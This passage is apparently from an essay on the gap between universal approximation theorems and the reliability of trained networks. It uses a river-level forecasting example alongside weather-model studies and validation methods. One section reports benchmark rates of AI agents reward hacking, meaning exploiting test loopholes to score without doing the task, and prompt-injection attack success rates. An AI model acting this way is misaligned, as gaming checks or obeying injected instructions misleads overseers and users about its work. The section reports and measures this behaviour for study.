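In the example with the giveaway measurement, suppose that all the digits of $\delta$ read so far are zeros. If $\delta$ is positive, $x_2/\delta$ fits the data perfectly. If $\delta$ is exactly 0, no network of this size fits, and the best achievable outputs are far from the correct answers. The algorithm can ask for more digits, but it has to stop at some point, and if they are still all zeros, it can't tell which case it is in.

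This result is correct, but the network it concerns is not one anybody should want. If $\delta$ only shows up in the fortieth digit, the perfect fit needs weights of around $10^{40}$ and depends on a digit that no instrument can measure. Limiting the weights removes the problem for a continuous loss such as squared error. The lowest achievable loss then changes continuously with the data, and searching a fine enough grid of weights will find a network whose loss is close to it. That search would be hopelessly slow, so training is still difficult in practice because of the time it takes.

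In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a general version of this effect, in which the optimal value can be computable even when the optimal solution is not. A simple example is minimising $yx$ over $x$ from −1 to 1 for a given $y$. The minimum is $-|y|$, which changes continuously with $y$. The solution is $x=1$ for negative $y$ and $x=-1$ for positive $y$, and no algorithm that sees only finitely many digits of $y$ can always choose correctly when $y$ is close to 0. The wrong choice hardly matters there, because it gives a value only $2|y|$ above the minimum. But for a network, two choices that are equally good on the training data may still differ elsewhere.

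*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) shows that no single algorithm can learn every network with real-valued weights exactly from data. It also shows that this obstacle disappears if the result need not be exact, and that it does not arise, or can partly be overcome, when all the numbers come from a fixed grid, as they do on a computer. Rounding to that grid brings back one problem, because no algorithm can always decide which grid value faithfully represents a real number. For example, a measurement whose digits so far read 0.4999 might be just below ½ or exactly ½.

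### Certificates and rounding

Some approximation theorems guarantee stability as well as accuracy. They use interval arithmetic, a simple way to check a network on a whole range of inputs. Each unit receives a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, and computes limits for its own output. The true outputs always lie within the final limits, but these can be much too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for the possibility that two units depend on the same input.

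For example, write $r(t)$ for $\max(0,t)$ and compare two networks:

$$r(t)-r(t-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-r\big(1-r(t)\big).$$

Both networks compute the same ramp, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The output is therefore 1 for every $t$ between 1 and 2. On that interval, interval arithmetic gives the useless bound $[1,2]-[0,1]=[0,2]$ for the first network and exactly 1 for the second.

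The interval universal approximation theorem states that for every continuous target on a compact set and every tolerance, some ReLU network has interval limits within that tolerance of the target's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. Every stable target therefore has an accurate approximating network that interval arithmetic can certify as stable. But as the ramp shows, the interval limits depend on the network's weights and not only on the function they compute, so training could learn the right function in a form that interval arithmetic can't certify.

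Certified training is meant to avoid this by including the interval bounds in the loss, but its results are still far from what the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the ReLU networks published by 2025 had certificates for only about a third of the test pictures, for changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each colour value.

A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic can also fail on a computer that rounds every intermediate result. Floating-point versions of the theorem account for this rounding and show that a network can match the rounded target exactly, which is possible because a computer has only finitely many numbers. But five single-precision measurements between 0 and 1 have about $10^{45}$ possible combinations, and nobody could build or train a network that handles each one separately.

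### Bounds that take good training as given

Many theorems about generative models avoid the question of training by assuming that it went well. Arsenyan and colleagues do this for diffusion models. They bound the $W_2$ distance between the model's output and the true distribution, on the assumption that the network's score, which steers the removal of noise, is accurate. Each of the model's steps computes

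$$Z_{k+1}=(1+h)Z_k+2h\,\tilde s(Z_k)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi_k,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $\tilde s$ is the network's score at the current noise level and $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise.

For example, if a river level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, the true score at every noise level is minus the distance from the mean. If the network's score is off by a constant $b$, the level shifts by $D_k$ after $k$ steps, where $D_{k+1}=(1-h)D_k+2hb$, and this shift never exceeds $2b$. A score error of at most 0.025 per metre at every point therefore keeps the $W_2$ error below 0.05 m, apart from the error due to the finite number and size of the steps.

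Random errors matter much less because they average out over the steps. If each score has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the variance of the level rises by only about $2h$, or 0.02 m² for $h=0.01$. Arsenyan and colleagues prove this robustness for a wide class of distributions, and find in experiments that pictures generated with noisy scores look as good as those generated without the noise. They also reduce the number of steps needed for an error $\varepsilon$ in $D$ dimensions from about $D/\varepsilon^2$ to $\sqrt D/\varepsilon$. With constants set to one, the river example needs 20 steps instead of 400.

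These results require the average of the network's score to be close to the true score at every point in space, including points far from any data. Training lowers an average error over noisy versions of the data, and finite data generally can't guarantee a small error everywhere. Universal approximation theorems don't guarantee it either, because they cover only a compact set.

For a ReLU network the premise almost certainly fails. Because river levels lie between 0 and 10 m, the true score approaches a straight line with a particular slope far outside this range. A ReLU network also becomes a straight line far out, but unless its slope is exactly right, the error grows without limit. To keep the error bounded, though not necessarily small, one can train the network to estimate the original level from the noisy one, clip the estimate to 0–10 m and calculate the score from it.

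Earlier work assumed only a small average error under the true distribution of noisy data, which is closer to the training objective. Arsenyan and colleagues note that their own proof needs only a small average error over the points the model visits. This requirement is weaker than accuracy everywhere, but it can't be checked from the training loss. The model visits different points from the data if its score is wrong, and the usual loss stays positive by an unknown amount even for a perfect score, because the exact noise added to an example can't be recovered from the noisy result.

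### Two arguments from universality

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that universality makes catastrophic failure unavoidable. The argument has three parts. First, ReLU networks divide their inputs into regions separated by kinks, and more capable networks have more kinks. Second, almost all smooth functions are full of singularities, so a universal approximator must be able to reproduce them. Third, small perturbations fool trained networks in practice, which Yao takes as evidence that real tasks are themselves unstable.

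A kink is a change of slope and need not involve any large change in the output. Approximate $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ by joining $n$ points on its graph with straight lines. The slope changes by only $2/n$ at each kink and never exceeds 2, so with a thousand pieces the network is more accurate than with ten and no less stable. This also contradicts Yao's quantitative theorem, which limits the share of inputs where a network is stable to

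$$K\exp(-\alpha C/\delta^d),$$

where $C$ is the network's size and $\delta$ the size of the perturbation. The network for $x^2$ is stable at every input, however large it is. The formula also runs the wrong way: a smaller perturbation should be easier to withstand, but it makes the limit smaller.

The part about smooth functions relies on Whitney's theorem on singularities. That theorem describes the typical singularities of smooth maps, such as folds, and doesn't imply that they are dense or that they are jumps. Networks also need not share the typical properties of smooth functions just because they can approximate all of them. For example, no fraction is irrational, even though fractions can approximate every real number and almost every real number is irrational.

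The remaining evidence comes from trained networks. Perturbations that fool them are a persistent problem, but people still recognise the perturbed pictures, so the instability can't simply be a property of the task. Yao adds that the Fisher information matrix of trained networks, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the weights, has eigenvalues of very different sizes. This spread doesn't by itself show that a network is sensitive to changes in its input, because adding a weight that has no effect makes the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue infinite without changing the network's response to any input.

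The argument shows that a universal family contains dangerously unstable networks, so universality can't rule out catastrophic failure. But universality doesn't make failure inevitable for any particular network, and the interval theorem contradicts the claim that accuracy on a stable target requires instability. Yao's corollaries that safe verification and interpretability tools are also impossible depend on the same flawed theorem, so they fail too.

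In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply to people who infer from universality that a large enough network could reproduce human intelligence. They object that the theorem does not establish whether training on finite data will find the right weights, applies only to fixed functions on compact sets, and presupposes a stable target. All three are sound objections to that inference. The gap between what the approximation theorems promise and what Adcock and Dexter's trained networks achieve is a clear example of the first.

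But training can succeed without a theorem that guarantees it. Trained networks beat compressed sensing on the rougher function of eight inputs, although no theorem predicted that they would. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a further premise to support their thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible, namely that intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic and that adequate models of them can't be obtained.

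A process is non-ergodic if the average along one history can differ from the average over many. One example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, while a typical player loses about 5%. Yet this process is easy to learn, because the same two factors apply in every round and both appear in a short record. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simpler than real complex systems, but it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent learning. Learning fails when the rule changes in a way that can't be inferred from the data.

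The river can change in either of these ways. If the climate gets wetter, high measurements become more common, but the distribution of tomorrow's level given today's measurements may stay the same, in which case the network's target is unchanged. If engineers dredge the riverbed, the same measurements lead to different levels, and a network that came within 0.05 m of the old distribution may be a metre away from the new one.

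## Inputs outside the set that the theorem covers

A wetter climate can also produce measurements above the top of the scale. If 1 stands for the heaviest daily rainfall on record, the next record might be 1.1 or 1.3. Such an input lies outside the cube $[0,1]^5$, so a theorem about the cube does not bound the error there.

### One extra hidden unit

Take any ReLU network that meets the 0.05 m bound on the cube. Let $G(x,z)$ be the level it returns for measurements $x$ and random number $z$, and let $x_1$ be the rainfall. Now pick a number $M$ and define a second network:

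$$G_M(x,z)=G(x,z)+M\max(0,\,x_1-1).$$

The extra term is zero when $x_1 \le 1$, so the two networks return identical levels everywhere in the cube. At $x_1=2$, one unit outside the cube, every level from the second network is $M$ higher, so the $W_1$ distance between the two forecast distributions is exactly $M$. $M$ can be any height, whether a metre or a kilometre. Both networks satisfy the theorem and fit any record from inside the cube equally well.

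Trained networks can by accident contain first-layer ReLU units that output 0 for every training input. Plain gradient descent never changes the weights of such a unit. The unit may still become active on inputs outside the training data, and its contribution to the forecast then depends on the random initial weights.

A limit on slopes gives a weak error bound outside the cube. Suppose the river's law shifts by at most 1 m per unit of input there too, and the network's law has the same limit. At a distance $r$ beyond the edge, the error is then at most $0.05+2r$ metres, because the river can go up while the forecast goes down. The bound is 0.25 m when an input exceeds its previous record by a tenth of the scale, and 2.05 m when it exceeds the record by the whole scale. The river's limit may not hold outside the cube, though, because the river can respond differently once the water spreads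 over a flood plain or a dam has to open its gates.

The theorem also applies to a bigger compact set, such as $[0,2]^5$, but the crude grid then needs $40^5$ cells, 32 times as many as before. The larger problem is that the network has to match the river's law at twice the record rainfall, where nobody has measurements.

### Universality on the whole space

Van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, points out that the usual theorems allow the error outside the compact set to grow exponentially with the size of the input, or faster. He works out which functions networks can approximate on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$ with the same error tolerance for every input.

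Many continuous functions fail this test. A ReLU network with one input becomes a straight line far out, so it can't follow $\sin x$, which keeps oscillating, and $e^x$ outgrows every line. (Activation functions designed for these particular targets get around this.)

A network with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate, over the whole input space, any continuous target that fades to zero in every direction. This is surprising with two or more inputs, because each hidden unit depends on a single combination $a\cdot x$ of the inputs and so stays constant along every direction perpendicular to $a$. No finite sum of such units fades to zero in every direction unless it is zero everywhere. For two inputs, van Nuland's proof adds together $N$ ridges that cross the plane at evenly spaced angles, all passing near the origin and each with a height proportional to $1/N$. The ridges overlap near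 the origin and add up to a hump. Farther out they spread apart, and the network's output is only of order $1/N$. The ridges never end, but a large enough $N$ keeps the output far from the origin below the tolerance.

Depth also matters when the inputs range over the whole space. On a compact set, one hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. Van Nuland proves that on the whole space, some functions computed by networks with two hidden layers differ by at least a fixed amount from anything a network with one hidden layer can compute. His examples include a smoothed AND, which is close to 1 when two inputs are both high and close to 0 otherwise. Flood risk has this shape where a flood requires both heavy rain and fast snowmelt.

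Far out in almost any direction, a logistic unit outputs nearly 0 or nearly 1, and the other value in the opposite direction. So the network's outputs at any two such opposite points add up to the same number. For the AND, the correct outputs add up to 1 for "both high" and "both low", but to 0 for "only the first high" and "only the second high". Any single number differs from 1 or from 0 by at least ½, so the network's sum is off by at least ½ for one of these pairs. At least one of the four outputs is therefore wrong by ¼ or more, however many units the layer has.

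None of this determines what a trained network does beyond its data. Two possible rivers could behave identically for all inputs in the cube, differ by 5 m at $x_1=2$, and fade to zero much further out. By Van Nuland's theorem, a good network exists for each, but we can't tell from records in the cube which river is real. He writes that uniform approximation allows one, in theory, to train a network to a precision that holds for all inputs, but this requires knowing the target at all inputs. An earlier lemma in *The Universal Approximation Property* (2019), for networks modified so that they fade out too, also depends on such knowledge. Its proof picks a compact set outside which the target is nearly zero and approximates the target inside it, so the error is small far away because the target's behavior there was known in advance.

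What a trained network does far from its data therefore depends a lot on its architecture. A ReLU network continues in straight lines. A network of S-shaped units levels off in almost every direction and divides the distant inputs into wedges, and van Nuland notes that these wedges often appear in plots only slightly larger than the region with data. A river model built from S-shaped units will forecast a plateau for extreme rainfall even if the real river keeps rising.

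### When the mix of inputs changes

Often the inputs stay in the cube and only their frequencies change. Here there is a usable bound. Let $e(x)=W_1(P_x,Q_x)$ be the error at input $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the old and new distributions of inputs. If $e$ has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, then by duality

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\, e\le\mathbb{E}_\mu\, e+\Lambda\,W_1(\mu,\nu).$$

The triangle inequality bounds $\Lambda$ itself, since

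$$e(x)\le W_1(P_x,P_{x'})+e(x')+W_1(Q_{x'},Q_x).$$

So $\Lambda$ is at most the river's Lipschitz constant plus the network's, which here is 1 plus the network's.

Suppose the average error over the past decade was 0.05 m, the network's constant is 1, and every day's scaled rainfall rises by 0.02. Then $W_1(\mu,\nu)=0.02$, and the new average error is at most $0.05+2\times0.02=0.09$ m. This is a useful guarantee that doesn't require data from new floods.

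The bound still limits only the average error. If rainfall jumps from 0 to 1 on 2% of days and is otherwise unchanged, the distance is again 0.02 and the bound 0.09 m, but the entire increase in error may fall on those days, at 2 m each. Knowing the form of the shift also helps, because the raw records can't confirm a distance of 0.02. With five measurements, two samples of 11,000 days from the same distribution can easily be of order $11{,}000^{-1/5}\approx0.16$ apart.

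The bound is weaker for a steeper network. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer stretches distances gives an upper bound on the network's constant. A network with two hidden layers has three such factors, and if each is 10, the product is 1,000. For the same small shift in rainfall, the error bound is then $0.05+1{,}001\times0.02$, or about 20 m, which is twice the river's whole range of 10 m. With a constant of 100, it would be 2.07 m. Both bounds are looser than the 0.5 m bound for a forecaster who ignores the measurements and issues the true law for the centre of the cube every day. The network's true constant may be much smaller than the product, but somebody has to show that, because the approximation theorem doesn't limit the constant.

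### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training builds this bound into the choice of network. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the data. Robust training lowers the average loss under the worst distribution within some Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the data:

$$\min_f\ \max_{W_1(\nu,\hat\mu)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\,\ell_f.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the distribution of the training data and $\ell_f$ is the loss of network $f$. The worst case is at most the average loss on the data plus $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the method in effect penalises steepness in the loss.

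For a linear formula the two are equal. Suppose the forecast is $w\cdot x$, the loss is $|y-w\cdot x|$, only the inputs may move, and they may move anywhere. Measure distance, as before, by the largest change in any one measurement. An adversary does most harm by shifting every measurement by $\rho$ in whichever direction makes the error worse, so the worst-case loss is

$$\text{average of }|y-w\cdot x|\ +\ \rho\sum_j|w_j|.$$

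This is the same kind of penalty on absolute values that compressed sensing uses.

If two rain gauges are so close together that they almost always agree, the formulas $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $5x_1-4x_2$ give almost the same forecasts and fit the data about equally well. With $\rho=0.02$, the penalty is 0.02 m for the first formula and 0.18 m for the second, so robust training picks the first. If the first gauge later starts to read 0.02 too high, the forecast is off by 0.01 m, instead of the 0.10 m it would be off by with the second formula.

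Finding the exact worst case is usually infeasible for deep networks, so practical methods search for harmful changes near each training example. Someone also has to choose $\rho$, because the guarantee doesn't cover the shift that happens if $\rho$ is too small, and the penalty makes the forecast barely respond to the measurements if it is too large.

A more basic limit appears with the dredged riverbed, if levels are now 1 m lower than before. The distribution of inputs hasn't changed, so $W_1(\mu,\nu)=0$ and the bound still gives 0.05 m, while the actual error is about 1 m. The derivation assumed the same $P_x$ before and after. (Conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to forecasts, loses its guarantee in this case too.)

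For the guarantee to cover the dredging, the adversary must be able to move the levels as well as the inputs, and $\rho$ must be at least 1. If moving a level by 1 m counts as the same distance as moving an input by 1 unit, the worst-case loss for the linear formula becomes the average loss plus $\rho\max(1,\sum_j|w_j|)$. The guarantee then holds after the dredging, but the added term is the same for every formula with $\sum_j|w_j|\le1$. It therefore doesn't help training choose among these formulas, because the old data don't show whether the bed will get lower or higher. Finding that out requires measurements made after the dredging.

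### Storms and heat beyond the record

AI weather models have the river problem on a global scale, and researchers have tested them on events absent from the training data. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of one model, FourCastNet, on either all the data or data without any category 3 to 5 cyclones, then tested them on category 5 storms. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Every version had the same architecture, so the same approximation theorems applied to all of them, and neither the theorems nor the global scores could be used to tell which version would fail.

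They also removed strong cyclones from the training data, one ocean basin at a time. The model kept some skill on the strongest storms in that basin, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A record-breaking event in one place can therefore resemble events the model was trained on, which makes such events harder to interpret as a test of the model.

Zhang and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking heat and wind around the world in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, especially for heat. In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Most of the AI models in earlier studies gave a single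 forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they estimated the mean of possible outcomes. The physics-based benchmark was one simulated run, which may overshoot.

If the river's level on a given day is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, a perfect estimate of the mean is 2.5 m. The water still tops the 4 m wall on 6.7% of such days, and during each of these floods the estimate is at least 1.5 m below the actual level. Someone who evaluated the model only on floods would therefore judge it to be bad, even though its estimate of the mean is perfect.

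Wessel and colleagues therefore compared forecasts that each consist of many possible outcomes. The forecasts came from two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, and from the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, both raw and after a statistical correction. They covered air temperature over land for 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. A record was any value above the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

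| Record-breaking heat | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over raw physics, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records above every outcome in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every forecast in the raw physics ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead. The AI models, especially WeatherGen, still assigned substantial probability to values near the observed temperature.

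The ranking depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. The figures above use ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains about 796,000 records for the year. ERA5 contains about 623,000, and only 317,000 appear in both. When ERA5 was the reference, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. To settle the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with data from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better, by 7% and 10% at three days. Even so, about half of the station records were higher than every outcome the AI models forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

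I don't think these results prove that the models extrapolate, because the events were new only for a place and a time of year. An afternoon of 40 °C in London resembles many afternoons in Spain that were in the training data. Wessel and colleagues tested one variable in one year, and they leave open whether the models fail on inputs further from the training data. The study does refute the claim that AI forecasts of record heat are currently worse than physics-based ones.

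Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested forecasts of 178 cyclones by models including GenCast and FGN (the research names of WeatherGen and WeatherNext2). In 2025, 41 storms had enough usable tracks. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability density than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both models underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

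The weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a network that reproduced its training data perfectly would do the same. Later training on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, did not remove the bias. The bias was also not visible in average scores. On the storms of 2021–2023, GenCast scored 3–5% better around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of the model in the cyclone-removal experiment. Yet for roughly the first six days, GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

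### The same theorems, very different language models

The restriction to a compact set hardly matters for language models. A prompt is a list of tokens, limited in length and drawn from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts, and every finite set is compact. Insofar as today's language models are transformers, the same universality results apply to all of them on every possible prompt. If those results supported reliability, the models should be about equally reliable.

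Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's reports from October and November 2026 put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

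These differences are not simply differences in knowledge, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more than three times as many wrong ones. The test's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Together with the hallucination rates, this implies that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and Opus about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

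Rates of cheating vary even more. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at the lowest of these rates, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, if each is independent.

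Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. The attacker deliberately searches for prompts that training did not prepare the model for. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Comparisons between companies mix up many causes, including size, data and training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) allows a more controlled comparison. Across 13 models, the rate of exploiting shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it varied sharply with post-training. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which was also tested, share an architecture and started from the same base network, so any approximation theorem that covers one also covers the other. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes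 tasks points to larger problems* quotes a similar explanation of cheating in general from Gray Swan: if training gives the reward whenever a test is passed, the model may learn to satisfy the test and skip the actual work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with near-zero cheating rates on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. This suggests that training suppressed the shortcuts only where the models could still find an honest solution. Blocking the shortcuts in the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering the share of tasks the models completed.

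## Checks on the trained network that can support a reliability claim

Evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the trained network itself, either from its performance on data not used in training or from its weights. Most of these checks need no approximation theorem and would work equally well for a lookup table.

### Measuring Wasserstein error from samples

For a single output, the $W_1$ distance between two samples of equal size is easy to compute. It is the average gap between their values when both samples are sorted and paired in order, smallest with smallest. If the river's levels are 1, 2 and 6 m and the model's are 2, 2 and 3 m, the gaps are 1, 0 and 3 m, so $W_1$ is 1.33 m. With several outputs there is no order to sort by, and the standard method solves an optimisation problem with one variable for every possible pair, which means 121 million variables for two samples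 of 11,000 days.

A sample also differs from the distribution it was drawn from. For one output, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies with 95% confidence that the fraction of $n$ independent days with a level of at most $s$ is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the true probability, for all $s$ at once. For a 30-year record of 11,000 days, this bound is 0.013, which gives a $W_1$ error of at most 0.13 m over a 10 m range. With $d>2$ outputs, the worst-case $W_1$ error falls only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$.

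Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, get much better bounds in high dimensions by calculating them from the data. They use part of the data to divide the space of outcomes into regions, then count how many of the remaining samples fall into each region to get a confidence interval for that region's probability. Finally, they use a solver to bound how far any distribution that fits all the intervals can be from a simplified version of the data with one point per region.

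On a particle-physics dataset with 50 dimensions and 125,000 samples, the new bound on $W_2$ was 0.53, compared with 11.77 for the standard method. The data lie in a unit cube with a diagonal of 7.07, so $W_2$ between distributions on the cube can't exceed 7.07, and the standard bound rules out no possible value. To apply the new bound to a generator, one adds the distance between the generator's distribution and the simplified data. The method requires independent samples and a known limit on their range.

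Forecasts need a different kind of check, because the checks above all concern one fixed distribution. A model that forecast the year-round distribution every day would pass them.

### Scoring a forecast that gets one outcome

The model forecasts a probability distribution for each day's river level, but only one level is observed. Scoring the forecast by its $W_1$ distance to a point mass at the observed level $y$ rewards false certainty. This distance is the average of $|X-y|$ over draws $X$ from the forecast. Suppose the level is normally distributed with mean 2.5 m and standard deviation 1 m. A perfect forecast then has an average distance of 1.13 m, while a model that predicts exactly 2.5 m gets a lower and therefore better score of 0.80 m.

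The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(Q,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|=\int\big(G(s)-\mathbf 1[y\le s]\big)^2ds,$$

where $G(s)$ is the forecast probability of a level of at most $s$, and $\mathbf 1[y\le s]$ is 1 if $y\le s$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds. For a fixed $s$, the indicator has mean $F(s)$ and variance $F(s)(1-F(s))$, where $F(s)$ is the true probability. The average score is therefore

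$$\int\big(G(s)-F(s)\big)^2ds+\int F(s)\big(1-F(s)\big)ds.$$

The first term is zero only if the forecast is right, and the second does not depend on the forecast. Lower scores are better. In the example, the perfect forecast now scores 0.56 m, and the falsely certain one still scores 0.80 m.

The first term would give a bound on the Wasserstein error, since on a 10 m range $W_1$ is at most the square root of the product of 10 m and that term. But the score gives only the sum of the two terms, and the second is unknown for a real river. An average score of 0.60 m could come from a perfect forecast of an erratic river or a poor forecast of a steady one. We can therefore use the CRPS to rank two models on the same days, because the unknown term cancels, but not to measure how far either is from the truth.

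Even ranking models can take a lot of data. If a model's law is correct except that it is 5 cm too high, its average score in this example is only 0.0007 m worse than a perfect forecast's. The daily difference between the two scores varies by about 0.03 m, so the average difference reaches two standard errors only after roughly 6,700 independent days. Comparing observed levels with the forecast means would reveal the same shift after 1,600 days, but only because the error has the same sign every day.

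### Calibration and classifiers

Calibration tests check whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. On days when the model gives a 10% chance that water will top the wall, this should happen about 10% of the time. With 400 such days, the observed frequency is normally within 3 percentage points of the true one. That is far more precise than the 22 points the theorem's 0.05 m allows, but it is an average over those days. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes a similar test for intervals, where 68% intervals should contain the true value 68% of the time.

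A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If the water tops the wall on 2% of days, a model that outputs a probability of 2% every day is right on average, but its forecast is no higher on the days when this happens. Calibration tests therefore need to be paired with a score like the CRPS, or repeated separately for wet and dry days.

A second network can search for errors that depend on the measurements. This network is a classifier that receives each day's measurements twice, once with the observed level and once with a level drawn from the forecast, and is trained to tell the two pairs apart. If it gives a probability $C$ that a pair is real, then $C/(1-C)$ estimates the ratio of how often that level occurs after those measurements to how often the model predicts it. A value of $C=0.75$ means three times as often. Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that this works for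 conditional distributions because the inputs are distributed identically in the real and forecast pairs. The year-round forecast would fail this check quickly, since it often predicts low water after heavy rain.

If the classifier does no better than guessing, either the forecasts are good or the classifier has missed the errors. Adding an error of known size, for example by raising all forecasts above 3 m by 0.3 m, tests how sensitive the classifier is. The classifier also reacts to harmless differences. If the model's output is a histogram on 200 fixed levels, the classifier can recognise nearly every forecast from its exact value, even though rounding changes the values by at most 2.5 cm.

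No single measure finds every kind of error, as Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, conclude in their guide to validating machine learning in physics:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between $F$ and $G$, responds mostly to errors near the middle of a distribution and is weak in the tails.
- Sliced Wasserstein distance projects data with many dimensions onto random lines and averages the one-dimensional distances. It can miss errors in how the outputs depend on each other.
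- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the similarity between samples. With a suitable measure of similarity it is zero only for identical laws, but estimates of it get noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

Diefenbacher and colleagues add that a single overall number can hide a local error, and that with enough samples every test will find some difference. They recommend measuring the size and location of the remaining errors. For the river, the errors that matter most are near and above 4 m.

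If the network's task is to imitate a random simulator, running the simulator many times on the same input allows a direct comparison of their conditional laws. *PosteriorBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that reconstruct physical fields, using MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance. For one river level, 10,000 runs reduce the sampling error to about 1 cm. The result holds only for the inputs tested and does not show whether the simulator resembles the river.

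### Counting failures

The simplest check counts how often the model fails. A failure has to be something observable, such as a flood without a warning. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

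A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs. For a daily forecast, 30,000 trials take 82 years. A 30-year record without a failure supports only a claim of at most about one failure in ten years.

The bound requires independent trials from the same conditions as actual use. If the weather comes in ten-day spells, 30,000 days may count as only about 3,000 independent trials. The network must also be fixed before the test. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, and runs 30,000 separate trials on each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Allowing for 20 attempts doubles the trials needed for each version to 60,000.

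A model can also have a low failure rate over all days but a high one on dangerous days. If a dangerous combination of snowmelt and rain occurs on one day in 11,000 and the model misses it every time, its failure rate is still below one in 10,000. The flood office should therefore measure the failure rate for floods separately. If the record has 12 floods and the model warned of all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is 22%.

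### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the common split version, which sets aside $n$ calibration examples that training did not use:

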